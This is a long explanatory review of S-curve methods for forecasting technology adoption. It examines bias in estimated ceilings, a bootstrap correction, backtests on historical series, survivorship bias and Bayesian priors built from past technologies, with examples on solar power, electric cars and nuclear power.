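Across the same set of fits, nonlinear least squares gives a median estimated ceiling that is too low and a mean that is far too high. This happens because early data provide information about the ceiling, L, only through the slowdown in growth, which is proportional to 1/L. Random errors raise or lower the estimate of 1/L by similar amounts, but lowering it changes the estimate of L much more. An estimate of 1/L that is too high by 0.95/L gives a ceiling about half the true one, while an estimate that is too low by the same amount gives a ceiling 20 times the true one. If the estimate is slightly lower still, no finite ceiling fits best.

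Suppose five analysts fit five such series and get 0.2L, 0.5L, 0.7L, 5L and 50L. The median is 0.7L and the mean is 11L. Their forecasts for next year would be almost the same. For the distant future, the median forecast would be too low and the mean would be more than ten times the true value.

That average is partly arbitrary, because Wagenvoort limited estimates to 100 times the true ceiling, and a higher limit would have raised the mean. Averaging many fitted curves into one forecast has the same problem, because the result depends on how the software treats fits with no finite ceiling. The median is much less sensitive to these choices.

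### The source of the bias

Wagenvoort attributes the low ceiling estimates to the geometry of S-curves because they appeared with three types of random error. But one of the thesis's own checks suggests that the fitting method matters at least as much. In that check, each observation is off by a random percentage. At low shares of the ceiling, such data are almost indistinguishable from those in the main simulation if σ is the same. Yet when Wagenvoort fitted the curve to the logarithm of the data, with σ at 0.1, the estimates were approximately unbiased even at an early stage. Low estimates appeared only when σ increased to 0.25. Two fitting methods therefore gave medians of roughly L and 0.4L on nearly the same data, which is hard to reconcile with a bias caused by the curve's shape.

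The narrow range of the matched estimates is also strange. With fifty observations that stop at 5% of the ceiling and have errors of 10%, the estimate of 1/L has a standard error of about 1.8/L. In more than a quarter of such series, the best fit should have no finite ceiling, so the estimated ceiling should rise to the software's limit. Yet according to the thesis, the matched estimates never exceeded 2L. The search probably stopped on the flat ridge before it reached the best fit.

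If so, the figure of 0.4L is partly a result of the software. Other evidence also suggests that typical estimates are too low, but by less: 0.7L from nonlinear least squares, a 20% shortfall in the Bass simulations, and a median of 80 for a capacity of 100. For a forecaster with one series, the scatter around this bias is a bigger problem than the bias itself.

### A correction by bootstrap

If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can try to remove it. Wagenvoort does this with a parametric bootstrap, which means simulating artificial data from the fitted model to learn how the fitting method behaves. The procedure has five steps:

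1. Fit the logistic to the real data with the matched method. This gives a ceiling, a growth rate, an inflection point and a noise level σ.
2. Generate artificial series with the same growth rate and noise level, and cut them at many different stages of the curve. In the tests there were 200 series for each stage.
3. Fit all of these series with the same method. For each stage, record the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one, and the average time between the last observation and the estimated inflection point.
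4. Find the stage at which that time is closest to the one in the real fit. This is the best guess at how far along the real series is.
5. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then refit the other parameters with the new ceiling.

If the ratio is 0.4 and the original fit put the ceiling at 30% of households, for example, the corrected ceiling is 75%.

The artificial series can have any ceiling, because multiplying the data and the ceiling by the same factor leaves the Fisher–Pry scale unchanged. This works only if the errors are proportional to the level. If every observation had an error of plus or minus 100 units, a series with a higher ceiling would be relatively less noisy. The forecaster would then need to know the true ceiling to generate suitable data.

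In 1,000 simulated series that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4L to about L, and the middle half of the corrected estimates ran from 0.6L to 1.25L. When the noise level σ was 0.2 instead of 0.1, the corrected median was only 0.3L to 0.8L for series that stopped between 1% and 5%. The correction worked well at the higher noise too when Wagenvoort supplied the true growth rate and noise level instead of estimates, so the low medians came from errors in those two estimates.

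These results deserve some caution. If 1/L has a standard error of 1.8/L, data from 5% of the ceiling should not support a range as narrow as 0.6L to 1.25L. The correction also raises all fits assigned to the same stage by the same factor, including those that were already right. The thesis acknowledges that the correction requires the correct curve, the correct type of error and a series with no structural breaks, but the tests were constructed to meet all of these conditions.

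Wagenvoort applies the method to solar power and electric vehicles as an illustration. He compares the results with an International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario that leads to net-zero emissions by 2050.

| Series | Level in 2024 | Corrected projection for 2030 | IEA scenario for 2030 | Yearly observations | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 1,852 GW | 9,035 GW | 6,699 GW | 50 | 0.52 |
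| Electric share of new vehicle sales | about 20% | about 70% | 65% | 15 | 0.42 |
| Electric share of all vehicles | about 5% | over 25% | 22% | 15 | 0.36 |

The solar projection amounts to growth of 30% a year for six years. The sales share has a precedent in Norway, where it rose from 22% to 80% between 2015 and 2021 with extensive policy support.

All three series are far noisier than the data on which the correction worked. The correction was already losing accuracy at a σ of 0.2, and the estimated σ for these series ranges from 0.36 to 0.52. The simulated case closest to the vehicle series has 20 observations and a σ of 0.5, and its uncorrected ceilings were too high. The vehicle data may therefore lack the bias that the method was meant to remove. Wagenvoort calls the projections exploratory, and they have no probability ranges. Even if they prove accurate, they will be weak evidence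 for the correction, because other methods can also project continued fast growth.

### Amara's law

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Wagenvoort proposes a statistical reading in which early fits put the growth rate too high, which inflates near-term forecasts, and put the ceiling too low and the inflection point too early, which lowers long-term forecasts.

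The long-term half of the claim follows from the simulations, at least for the median forecast. The short-term half conflicts with the chapter's results, in which the median estimated growth rate is within 1% of the true rate. A growth rate that is 1% too high (0.303 instead of 0.3) raises a forecast five years ahead by at most 1.5%, and the low estimated ceiling reduces the forecast by more than that.

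The size of the two effects can be measured without noise. If the true logistic from the simulation is stopped ten years before its inflection point, and a logistic with a ceiling of 0.4L is fitted to the logarithms of the 50 values, the best-fitting growth rate is only 0.2% too high. The resulting forecast is 7% too low after one year, 20% after five years and 42% after ten. It is never too high, because a curve that bends too early runs slightly above the data in the middle of the series and below them at the end, then falls further behind.

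The argument still fails when errors in the growth parameters are larger. In the Bass simulations, q could be 30% too high, but p and m were too low in the same conditions, and both errors lower the forecast. The means from nonlinear least squares don't match Amara's law either, because they are far too high in the long run.

A bias in curve fitting might still help explain why some long-term forecasts, including the official ones for solar power, were too pessimistic. But not all of those forecasts came from fitted S-curves, and Amara's law is about the expectations of people in general, most of whom have never fitted a curve.

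### The assumption behind every simulation

A simulation cannot show whether real technologies follow the curve that the researcher chose. In the studies of Bass and logistic fits, the ceiling is fixed from the first day and the errors come from a known distribution. A real ceiling can move when prices fall, a government changes its subsidies or a rival product appears, and simulated data cannot show how often that happens.

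The choice of curve can reverse the direction of a result. In Bemmaor and Lee's simulations, changing the skew turned a rising ceiling estimate into a falling one. The bias study assumes a symmetric logistic for its main results, but in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) conclude from 120 mature technologies that an asymmetric curve describes them better.

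In a simulation, there is also no doubt about what the series counts. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) argues that misuse of S-curves usually comes from how people interpret them, not from the curve itself. People confuse one kind of series with another, and they are especially likely to fit curves overconfidently when a technology is still in its formative phase. The simulated forecasters had the right series and usually the right family of curves, yet many still missed the ceiling by a factor of two or more. Real forecasters may also choose the wrong curve, and the error this adds can only be estimated from technologies whose later growth is already on record.

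## Tests of fitted curves on historical adoption series

Refrigerators and colour televisions finished spreading long ago, so a researcher can fit a growth curve to the early part of their adoption records and compare its forecast with the rest. Unlike a simulation, this kind of backtest doesn't require assuming a true curve. But the result still depends on which technologies the researcher chooses and the date at which they cut each series.

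### How a backtest works

The forecast origin is the last date whose data the method may use, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the target date. The tester fits a curve to the data up to the origin, then records the error of its forecast at each horizon. Many testers then move the origin forward by one observation and repeat. This produces more errors to average, but they aren't independent, because forecasts for the same product made in 2006 and 2007 share most of their data and will often miss in the same direction.

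The usual error measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of the actual value. It penalizes low forecasts less than high ones, because a forecast of zero is only 100% off while a forecast of ten times the actual value is 900% off. The root mean square error squares the misses before averaging them, so a few large misses dominate. Comparing the logarithms of the forecast and actual values avoids MAPE's bias towards low forecasts, since forecasts of half and double the actual value then count as equally wrong.

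A strict backtest uses the figures that a forecaster would have had at the time, not later revisions. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports that when he revisited a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

The result also depends heavily on how much of its ceiling the series has reached at the forecast origin. The table below shows four simple rules applied to the noise-free logistic used earlier, which starts at 10 and has a growth rate of 0.5 and a ceiling of 2,000. "No change" repeats the last value. "Straight line" adds the last yearly gain again every year, and "damped trend" also adds a gain every year but shrinks it by a fifth each time. "Constant growth" repeats the last percentage gain, as an exponential would.

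| Origin | Share of the ceiling reached | No change | Damped trend | Straight line | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 4% | −83% | −68% | −58% | +16% |
| Year 8 | 22% | −68% | −42% | −24% | +67% |
| Year 12 | 67% | −29% | +1% | +22% | +55% |
| Year 16 | 94% | −5% | +3% | +9% | +11% |

*Error of the forecast four years ahead.*

Exponential growth is by far the best rule when adoption is at 4% of its ceiling and the worst when it is at 67%. A tester would recommend exponential growth after cutting off every series in year 4, but the damped trend after cutting them off in year 12. The average error from a backtest is therefore of little use to a forecaster unless the tester also reports how close adoption was to its ceiling when the forecasts were made.

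### Comparisons of curve types

Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam ran several comparisons of growth curves. One of these, *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), applied 17 models to 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries. It scored the forecasts by mean absolute percentage error and root mean square error over the last 10 or 11 years of each series.

Three years later, in *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they counted 29 models that the literature recommended for such forecasts. They sorted the models into three classes by the timing of the inflection point and tested them on simulated series. Identifying a suitable class was easier than identifying the best model, so they kept several plausible models and combined their forecasts. The combined forecasts tended to beat the individual ones.

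Model selection supplemented measures of fit with a measure of stability, which is how well a model forecasts one step ahead as new observations arrive.

Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the wider literature and drew four principles from it:

1. No single model is best for every diffusion process.
2. Forecasts that estimate a fixed ceiling from the data, and do not depend on forecasts of other variables, are hard to beat.
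3. Simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones.
4. Short-term forecasts are a good indication of whether a model is appropriate.

The third principle is consistent with the mixed results of Bemmaor and Lee's more general curve on real series. The fourth helps less with very early data, because at that stage curves with very different ceilings give almost the same forecast for the following year.

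Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998), in *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models*, tested eight models and three estimation methods on 19 data sets for packaged consumer goods. They found that forecast accuracy was systematically related to both the model and the estimation method. A ranking of curves may therefore not hold for a forecaster who fits them by a different method.

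### Ceilings estimated from the data

The second principle means only that other methods rarely do better, so the estimated ceiling may still be badly wrong. It is therefore compatible with the simulations, where ceilings estimated from early data varied widely and were typically too low.

An alternative to a fixed ceiling is one that varies from year to year with outside conditions. Meade, in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, shows both approaches for business telephones in Britain. If the ceiling depends on national income, for example, a forecaster first has to predict income, and any error in that prediction carries over to the ceiling. A fixed ceiling could therefore easily give the better forecast, even if it is 15% too low.

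The results also depend on how far adoption had progressed at the point where the testers cut the series. Telephone networks were already many decades old in the 1990s, and the 1995 comparison held back only the last 10 or 11 years. Most of the forecasts therefore probably began well after the early phase, though the share of the ceiling reached must have varied between countries. The bias in Wagenvoort's main simulations had disappeared before the halfway point, so good ceiling estimates from telephone series cut later than that would not contradict the simulations.

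The ten-year horizon also made the telephone forecasts easier, because telephones took most of a century to spread. The results are therefore weak evidence for fitting a ceiling to five years of data on a new product. Meade lists the high uncertainty of forecasts made before the inflection point as a weakness of diffusion models.

### Accuracy by portion of the curve observed

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives a rule of thumb that when half the curve has been observed and errors are below 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis later quoted 95% confidence for about the same conditions. Both figures assume that the real curve is a logistic.

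The precision of a fitted ceiling also depends on the number of observations. Suppose a forecaster has 20 evenly spaced observations that run from 1% to 50% of the ceiling, with independent errors of 10%. By the standard least-squares formula, the 90% range for the ceiling runs from about a third below the true value to about half above it. Narrowing the range to roughly 20% either way takes about a hundred observations, which few yearly adoption series have.

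Modis also reports from long experience that logistic fits are biased towards low ceilings. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the observations and keep the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. When two critics, Golden and Zantek, published this error, Modis replied that it was within the expected margin for 95% confidence. He may be right, but a single outcome can't show whether such margins are calibrated. The remedy is also hard to backtest, because the forecaster must judge which ceilings are reasonable.

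Parvin, Beruvides and Tercero-Gómez (2022), in *In Situ Technological Innovation Diffusion Rate Accuracy Assessment*, examined 42 technologies, from the landline telephone to the tablet. They fitted a logistic and a Bass model to the first 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of each life cycle and estimated the diffusion rate. The table gives the percentage errors in that rate for each model.

| Life cycle observed | Median errors | Largest overestimates | Largest underestimates |
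|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1% and +14% | 266% and 286% | 44% and 53% |
| 60% | +3% and +8% | 254% and 273% | 42% and 47% |
| 70% | −1% and +4% | 56% and 61% | 33% and 38% |
| 80% | −2% and +1% | 66% and 70% | 25% and 25% |
| 90% | −2% and −1% | 9% and 7% | 16% and 15% |

At the halfway point, the typical error is modest, but in the worst cases the estimated rate is nearly four times the final one. These outliers raise the mean errors to 14% and 28%. A forecaster with only one series can't tell whether that series is typical or an outlier.

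The final rate is an estimate from a fitted curve. With complete data, the logistic and Bass models agree to within 10% on the maximum rate for 37 of the 42 technologies, but they differ by 25% for television. The errors therefore measure how much a model's estimate changes as data arrive more than how far it is from an observed value.

The earliest cutoff tested was 50% of the life cycle, so the study provides no direct evidence on fits at 5%. Outliers increased sharply when the cutoff moved from 70% to 60%, which suggests that earlier fits would be even worse.

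### Short-range methods and combined forecasts

If an early series says more about next year than about the ceiling, a method with no ceiling may forecast next year better than an S-curve. Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2010), in *Forecasting with limited data*, tested this idea with ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own recent values and past errors. They used figures for the spread of broadband and mobile phones worldwide between 1998 and 2008, and also combined the two approaches:

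1. Fit an ARIMA model and forecast the next two half-years.
2. Add these two forecasts to the series as if they were observations.
3. Fit a logistic to the extended series.
4. Take the new logistic's values for the same two half-years as the final forecast.

The reasoning is that ARIMA will overshoot as growth slows, and a logistic curve fitted early will also be inaccurate. The second fit uses the ARIMA model's information about recent growth but bends the forecast towards a ceiling. The table gives the reported errors for forecasts one year ahead.

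| Data up to | Broadband: ARIMA | Broadband: logistic | Broadband: combined | Mobile: ARIMA | Mobile: logistic | Mobile: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| End of 2006 | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Mid-2007 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| End of 2007 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

(The reported percentages appear to be sums over the two half-years, so the average errors are probably half as large. The ranking stays the same.)

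The combination has the smallest error in all eight tests. For broadband, ARIMA gets worse as the curve progresses and the logistic gets better, much as the simple rules swapped ranks in the noise-free example. But the eight tests come from only two series, and their forecast periods overlap.

Christodoulos and colleagues also interpolated their half-yearly data from the source's annual figures. The "observation" for mid-2006 therefore contains information about the end of 2006, which is one of the values to forecast. In six of the eight tests, the basic form of the chosen ARIMA model extends the latest change in a straight line. With straight-line interpolation, that form's first forecast from mid-2006 would be exactly right whatever the actual end-of-2006 figure. The small errors in forecasts starting mid-year therefore exaggerate how accurate a forecaster could have been at the time.

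In a 1994 comparison, Gottardi and Scarso found that an asymmetric logistic outperformed ARIMA and the other diffusion models. Christodoulos and colleagues note that Meade and Islam questioned this result because many of the series recorded consumption or production instead of adoption.

Combining forecasts helps when their errors offset each other. If one forecast is 20% too high and another is 10% too low, their average is only 5% too high. But if every curve has too low a ceiling, their average will too. Averaging can also hide disagreement. The four electric-car forecasts for year ten average 23%, but a grid operator who saw only that number would not know how far apart they were.

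Simple benchmarks are often hard to beat over short horizons. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) tested four diffusion models on 25 series of technologies in decline. The Bass and logistic models performed best, but a straight line through the last three observations consistently matched or beat them over short horizons.

MacRae also asked 250 British managers with forecasting experience to forecast 12 of the series. Their pooled forecasts beat all four models when they saw the figures in a table, but they did worse when they saw the same data as a graph. A declining technology is easier to forecast in one respect, because its use can't fall below zero, whereas the ceiling of a new technology is unknown.

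A forecast of no change is an even simpler benchmark. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites a 1984 test by Schnaars on 98 annual series of consumer product sales. Over five years, no change was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. Yearly sales can rise or fall, so the latest value is a reasonable guess. It is a poor guess for a cumulative count of adopters at 4% of its ceiling, as the 83% miss in the noise-free example shows. Any proposed curve should at least beat both no change and a straight line on series of the same kind, cut off at a similar stage.

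### Failed technologies missing from the test sets

The 42 technologies in Parvin and colleagues' test set include the refrigerator, the microwave oven and the smartphone. Products like these leave long records because they succeeded. A product that reached 2% of households and vanished may never have appeared in a national survey, and it has no completed S-curve to test. The test set therefore contains mostly technologies that survived, which is a form of survivorship bias.

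Suppose 100 products have each reached 2% of households. Thirty go on to reach 80%, and the other seventy stall at 5%. If the test set includes only the thirty successes, a method that always predicts a ceiling of 80% gets every test case right, even though its prediction is 16 times the actual ceiling for the seventy that stalled. A method that always predicts 5% gets every test case wrong, although it is right for most of the products.

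Survivorship bias therefore makes high ceilings and continued growth look safer than they are. It also makes low estimates look like a fault of the method, though some would have been correct for products missing from the data. The low bias in the simulations has a different cause, since the researchers did not select successful technologies there. Errors will usually look too small overall, because the data omit failed products, which can stall suddenly or decline in ways an ordinary S-curve does not allow.

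Data requirements strengthen the effect. Christodoulos and colleagues needed at least 16 half-yearly figures and applied their method only once rapid growth had begun. Many failed technologies would never meet these conditions. MacRae also sees a "pro-innovation bias" in the research, which concentrates on the growth of new technologies, and found fewer series on decline than on growth.

Selecting completed technologies also has an effect in the opposite direction, because it leaves out those that are still growing and so favours curves with a ceiling. For a product at 2% of households, leaving out failures is probably the bigger problem, because the product may still fail. Methods that learn typical growth from earlier technologies have the same weakness if all their examples are successes.

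A fairer backtest would take every new product on sale in some past year, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow them all. If a product was withdrawn, the backtest would record its adoption as falling to zero instead of dropping it from the sample.

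## Adding information from outside the series

Someone with five early observations usually knows other things too, such as how many people could use the product, how quickly similar products spread, or when a subsidy will end. Forecasters commonly use this knowledge in four ways, each of which can add errors. They can estimate the ceiling separately, borrow parameters from an analogue (an earlier technology whose growth serves as a guide to the new one), combine the data with a prior built from many past technologies, or model people's reasons for adopting.

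### An independent estimate of the ceiling

The five-observation series used earlier starts at 10 and has a growth rate of 0.5 a year. Suppose it counts dental laboratories that own a new machine, and a trade register lists 3,000 laboratories. The exponential fitted to the five values passes 3,000 between years 11 and 12, so growth has to slow before then. If at least 1,000 laboratories do work that requires the machine, the ceiling must lie between 1,000 and 3,000.

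| Ceiling | Year 12 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 446 | 499 |
| 1,000 | 803 | 996 |
| 2,000 (true) | 1,339 | 1,982 |
| 3,000 | 1,723 | 2,960 |
| 6,000 | 2,415 | 5,841 |
| None | 4,034 | 220,265 |

The forecast for year 12 is now between 803 and 1,723. (Refitting k for each ceiling narrows the range slightly, to between 817 and 1,701.) The outside information helps much more for year 20, where it lowers the highest forecast from 220,265 to 2,960.

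But the register may give the wrong ceiling. If hospitals also start buying the machine and the true ceiling is 6,000, even the highest forecast is 29% too low in year 12 and 49% too low in year 20. If laboratories share machines and only 500 ever buy one, the lowest forecast is 80% too high in year 12 and double the true level in year 20. Neither mistake would be detectable from the first five observations, because curves with any of these ceilings can fit them to within about 1% with a small change in k.

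Market estimates can go wrong because people misjudge who will want a product. In *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, Albers (2004) recalls that T-Mobile first thought only business travellers would need a mobile phone, but millions of teenagers later bought one. Albers thinks surveys would not have helped much, because people can't say whether they would buy something they can't yet picture using.

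Even a correct ceiling leaves the timing uncertain. Wagenvoort tested this on mature technologies by taking the ceiling from the complete series and estimating only the growth rate and timing from early data. The table gives the median error in years of the predicted date for each later stage.

| Data up to | Technologies | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of ceiling | 56 | 4.7 late | 7.9 late | 12.0 late | 12.1 late |
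| 10% of ceiling | 86 | 1.1 late | 1.6 late | 3.3 late | 6.0 late |

Early and late predictions offset each other in these medians, so the typical miss was at least this large. A forecaster who knew the final level exactly, but had data only up to 2.5% of it, would typically have predicted that growth would reach the halfway point about eight years later than it did.

The assumed ceiling has little effect on near-term dates but a larger effect on later ones. In Wagenvoort's calculations for solar power, raising the ceiling from 26 to 40 terawatts means that capacity reaches 5.5 terawatts in 2029 instead of 2030, and 24.2 terawatts in 2039 instead of 2049.

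### Parameters from analogues

A product has no sales data before launch, so a forecaster must take the growth curve's parameters from elsewhere. The Bass model suits this because its rates of independent adoption, p, and imitation, q, do not depend on the size of the market. Albers cites a 1990 meta-analysis by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann that found averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, sales peak about six years after launch, and a third of the eventual buyers own the product after five years.

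Instead of the average product, forecasters can use products more similar to the new one, or simply the one that seems most similar. Where a product has already spread in some countries, they can use data from those countries to forecast the rest, as telephone companies did before entering Eastern Europe. In 1993 Barry Bayus forecast high-definition television by grouping past products with similar Bass parameters and price trends. Managers then weighted the groups by how well each described the new product.

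A formal model of similarity may not solve the problem. Albers describes a 1999 analysis in which Bähr-Sepplfricke related p and q for 20 consumer products and telephone services to features such as whether a product saves time or makes a good gift. The model explained 85% of the variance in the data used to fit it, but predicted less well in cross-validation, which tested it on data left out of the fit.

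Borrowed parameters may also be inconsistent with each other. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed that adding later data tends to raise the estimated ceiling and lower the estimated q. If a forecaster takes q from a short series and the ceiling from a long one, the combination may not describe any real product. Albers therefore proposes borrowing three features of the analogue's sales curve instead:

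1. the time of peak sales;
2. sales in the peak period as a share of all sales up to then;
3. cumulative sales up to the peak.

The first two determine p and q, and doubling the third gives the ceiling. (Doubling is exact only if p is negligible. With the average p and q, it makes the ceiling 8% too low.)

The check on this method covers 36 past series, but it uses the three features from each product's own history. It therefore tests whether those features can reproduce a known curve, not whether an analogue would have supplied the right features. For home computers, the reconstructed curve accounts for 99.7% of the variance in sales up to the peak, but over the whole series it fits worse than a flat line at average sales. Albers accepts this poor overall fit because companies care most about the period before the peak.

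### Analogues as a prior

A single analogue gives one curve with no margin of error. A Bayesian forecaster can instead use the spread among many analogues as a prior and update it with the new product's own data:

probability of the parameters given the data ∝ probability of the data given the parameters × prior probability of the parameters.

The result is the posterior distribution. Each set of parameters drawn from it gives one possible future, and together these futures form the forecast range.

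Maier and Scherer (October 2026) applied this method to privately owned electric cars in Germany in *Predicting future insurance markets*. They built the prior for p and q from published estimates for earlier products and updated it with quarterly registrations from July 2020 to January 2026. They also let actual adoption fluctuate randomly around the Bass curve. For comparison, they estimated p and q by nonlinear least squares, keeping the random fluctuations but leaving out the uncertainty in the two estimates. The resulting ranges were much narrower and shifted drastically as new data arrived.

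The choice of analogues strongly affects the forecast before any data arrive. The middle of this prior is at p = 0.003 and q = 0.25, compared with 0.03 and 0.38 in the meta-analysis. (One pair consists of medians and the other of means, but that explains only part of the gap in p.) With the lower values, sales peak after 17 years instead of six, and 3% of eventual buyers, instead of 33%, have adopted after five years. Comparing the speed of AI adoption with that of past household technologies involves the same choice. When Maier and Scherer replaced their prior with one based on studies of electric cars, the initial forecast changed noticeably, but the forecasts that used all the data were similar.

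They could not estimate the ceiling reliably this early, so they fixed it at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric. They also tried ceilings of 10, 20 and 30 million. With all the data included, the average forecasts up to 2040 were nearly the same for every ceiling from 20 million upwards, and the forecast for 10 million fell below the others only after 2030. In the latest forecast, new adoptions peak around 2056, so the ceiling would still have had little effect by 2040, and the agreement between the forecasts is not evidence that 41 million is right.

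Because the ceiling is fixed, the forecast ranges also leave out uncertainty about it. Their calibration is unknown, since the forecasts extend to 2040 and have not been scored. There is some reason for caution, because an earlier forecast, based on the first three years of data, was for fairly fast growth and was lowered considerably after growth weakened.

### The 120-technology study

Wagenvoort and colleagues built a prior for technologies in general and backtested it on 120 completed growth curves, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. They started with 1,362 series, cut off any final decline, and then applied these filters:

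| Filter | Series left |
|---|---|
| At least 10 observations | 958 |
| Level above 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 |
| At least 5 observations below 35% of the ceiling | 457 |
| One series per technology | 155 |
| No doubtful ceiling, partly by judgement | 121 |
| No near-duplicate of another series | 120 |

The judgement calls seem to have made little difference, because a larger set of 154 technologies gave similar results. The second filter matters more. It removes every technology that was still growing, and the sources already favoured successful technologies, so the survivorship bias described earlier applies here too.

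#### The asymmetry parameter

The model is a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with the same asymmetry parameter, β = 2/3, for every technology. This puts the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling. After rescaling each technology by its own ceiling, growth rate and timing, Wagenvoort and colleagues find that one curve explains 93% of the variance. Much of this fit comes from the rescaling, which already removes most of the differences between technologies, and logistic curves fit about as well.

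The case for β = 2/3 in particular is weaker. Separate estimates of β for each technology had a median of 1.28, which would put the inflection point above 50%. However, short series give scattered estimates even if every technology has the same β. Simulations with β = 1.28 came closest to the full set of estimates, but those with β = 2/3 matched better once the high estimates were left out. A third test, of how growth slows as a technology spreads, favoured 0.35. The value 2/3 is a compromise, but values between about 0.5 and 1 gave similar accuracy in the backtests. Estimating β separately for each technology made the forecast ranges worse.

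#### The forecasting procedure

1. Divide the series by its latest value, so that the ceiling becomes a multiple of the current level.
2. Set broad priors for the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise. The prior for the ceiling peaks at 36 times the current level.
3. Draw a million sets of parameters from the posterior and keep every hundredth.
4. Simulate a future path from each remaining set, with random errors that partly carry over from one year to the next. The median path is the point forecast.
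5. Widen the range around the median, more above it than below.

The last step widens the ranges, which proved too narrow in the backtests. The procedure replaces each simulated value y above the median M with M(y/M)^w. For values below the median, it uses the square root of w as the exponent. For a technology at 5% of its ceiling, w is 1.93, so an upper limit of three times the median becomes about eight times the median.

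#### Accuracy and calibration

The next table shows the results by how much of the curve the method was given. A typical miss of 2.5 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 2.5. Typical misses are medians across technologies, averaged over all later stages of growth. The calibration gap applies to the Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts. It is the largest difference, in percentage points, between a forecast percentile, such as the 80th, and the share of outcomes that fell below it.

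| Data up to | Miss: Bertalanffy–Richards | Miss: logistic | Miss: Gompertz | Gap before widening | Gap after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 30 | 14 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 22 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 22 | 14 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 17 | 12 |

According to the paper's abstract, forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling are typically accurate to within a factor of two. But in its own backtest, the median miss was a factor of 2.8 for the year in which a technology reached half its ceiling, and 2.4 for the year in which it reached the full ceiling. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for this test. Still, a typical miss by a factor of 2.5 is small compared with the hundredfold differences between curves that fit the same early data.

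The Gompertz curve has the smallest typical error once deployment reaches 10% of the ceiling. Wagenvoort and colleagues attribute this to a strong downward bias that happens to offset other errors. That may be true at 10%, but at 50% the Gompertz forecasts are less biased than those from their own curve. The best argument for their curve is its performance at 5%, where the median Gompertz forecast was about half the actual level.

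Widening the ranges helps but does not fully calibrate them. It still helped when refitted without the technology being forecast. A separate test used the true ceiling and data up to 10% of it to forecast the year in which each technology would reach the halfway point. The 90% ranges contained the true year for 45% of technologies before widening and 76% after.

#### Nuclear power and moving ceilings

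Nuclear power is a useful test because its growth stalled for reasons that no earlier data could have shown. With data up to 1974, the method's median forecast for 2024 is about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy, more than four times the actual 2,500, which falls near the bottom of the 95% range. By 1984, after the accident at Three Mile Island, growth had visibly slowed, and the forecast using data up to that year is reasonably close. The method's forecasts can therefore adjust to a slowdown once it has begun, but they allow for an unexpected one only by having a very wide range.

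Gas and hydropower output, by contrast, rose above the forecast range because their share of the world's energy stayed roughly constant while total demand grew by about 2% a year. Letting the ceiling grow by 2% a year fixed this, but oil grew more slowly than that and nuclear output fell slightly.

#### Solar power in 2050

This method produced the solar forecast quoted earlier, which has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours in 2050 and a 90% range of 13 to 470. Solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024, when the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources. For wind, whose growth shows signs of slowing, the median is about 5 petawatt-hours and the range is 4 to 17.

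A forecast made with data up to 2010 gives some support to the high median. Solar output in the following years stayed in the upper part of the forecast range, and the 2024 figure was only just inside the 95% limit. The upper end for 2050 is harder to believe because the method doesn't account for how much energy the world could use. It is 470 petawatt-hours, about 15 times today's total electricity generation. An independent bound on demand could lower the 2050 upper end, as the trade register did for the dental machines.

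### Priors that restate an opinion

In the dental example, ceilings of 1,000 and 20,000 fit the five values almost equally well. With errors of 5%, the data are only about 1% more probable under one ceiling than the other. A forecaster who starts with even odds on the two ceilings, or with odds of nine to one, will therefore end with almost the same odds. Any forecast of the final level will then depend mostly on what the forecaster believed before seeing the data.

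Changing the prior is a simple way to check for this. Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledge that solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from exponential, and that their finite ceiling comes from the prior and not from any observed levelling-off. They therefore also tried a much more pessimistic prior:

| Prior | Median ceiling before the data | Median ceiling after the data | Median forecast for 2050 |
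|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 113 | about 86 | about 80 |
| Pessimistic | 18 | 66 | about 63 |

*Petawatt-hours a year.*

The medians under the two priors started a factor of six apart and ended within about 30% of each other, mainly because the data ruled out low ceilings. With β = 2/3, growth should slow by about a fifth by the time a technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and solar shows no lasting slowdown. But this reasoning depends on the curve, because the same data are compatible with a much lower ceiling if growth can continue at full speed and then stop abruptly. Both priors use the same β, so the agreement between the final medians doesn't test that assumption.

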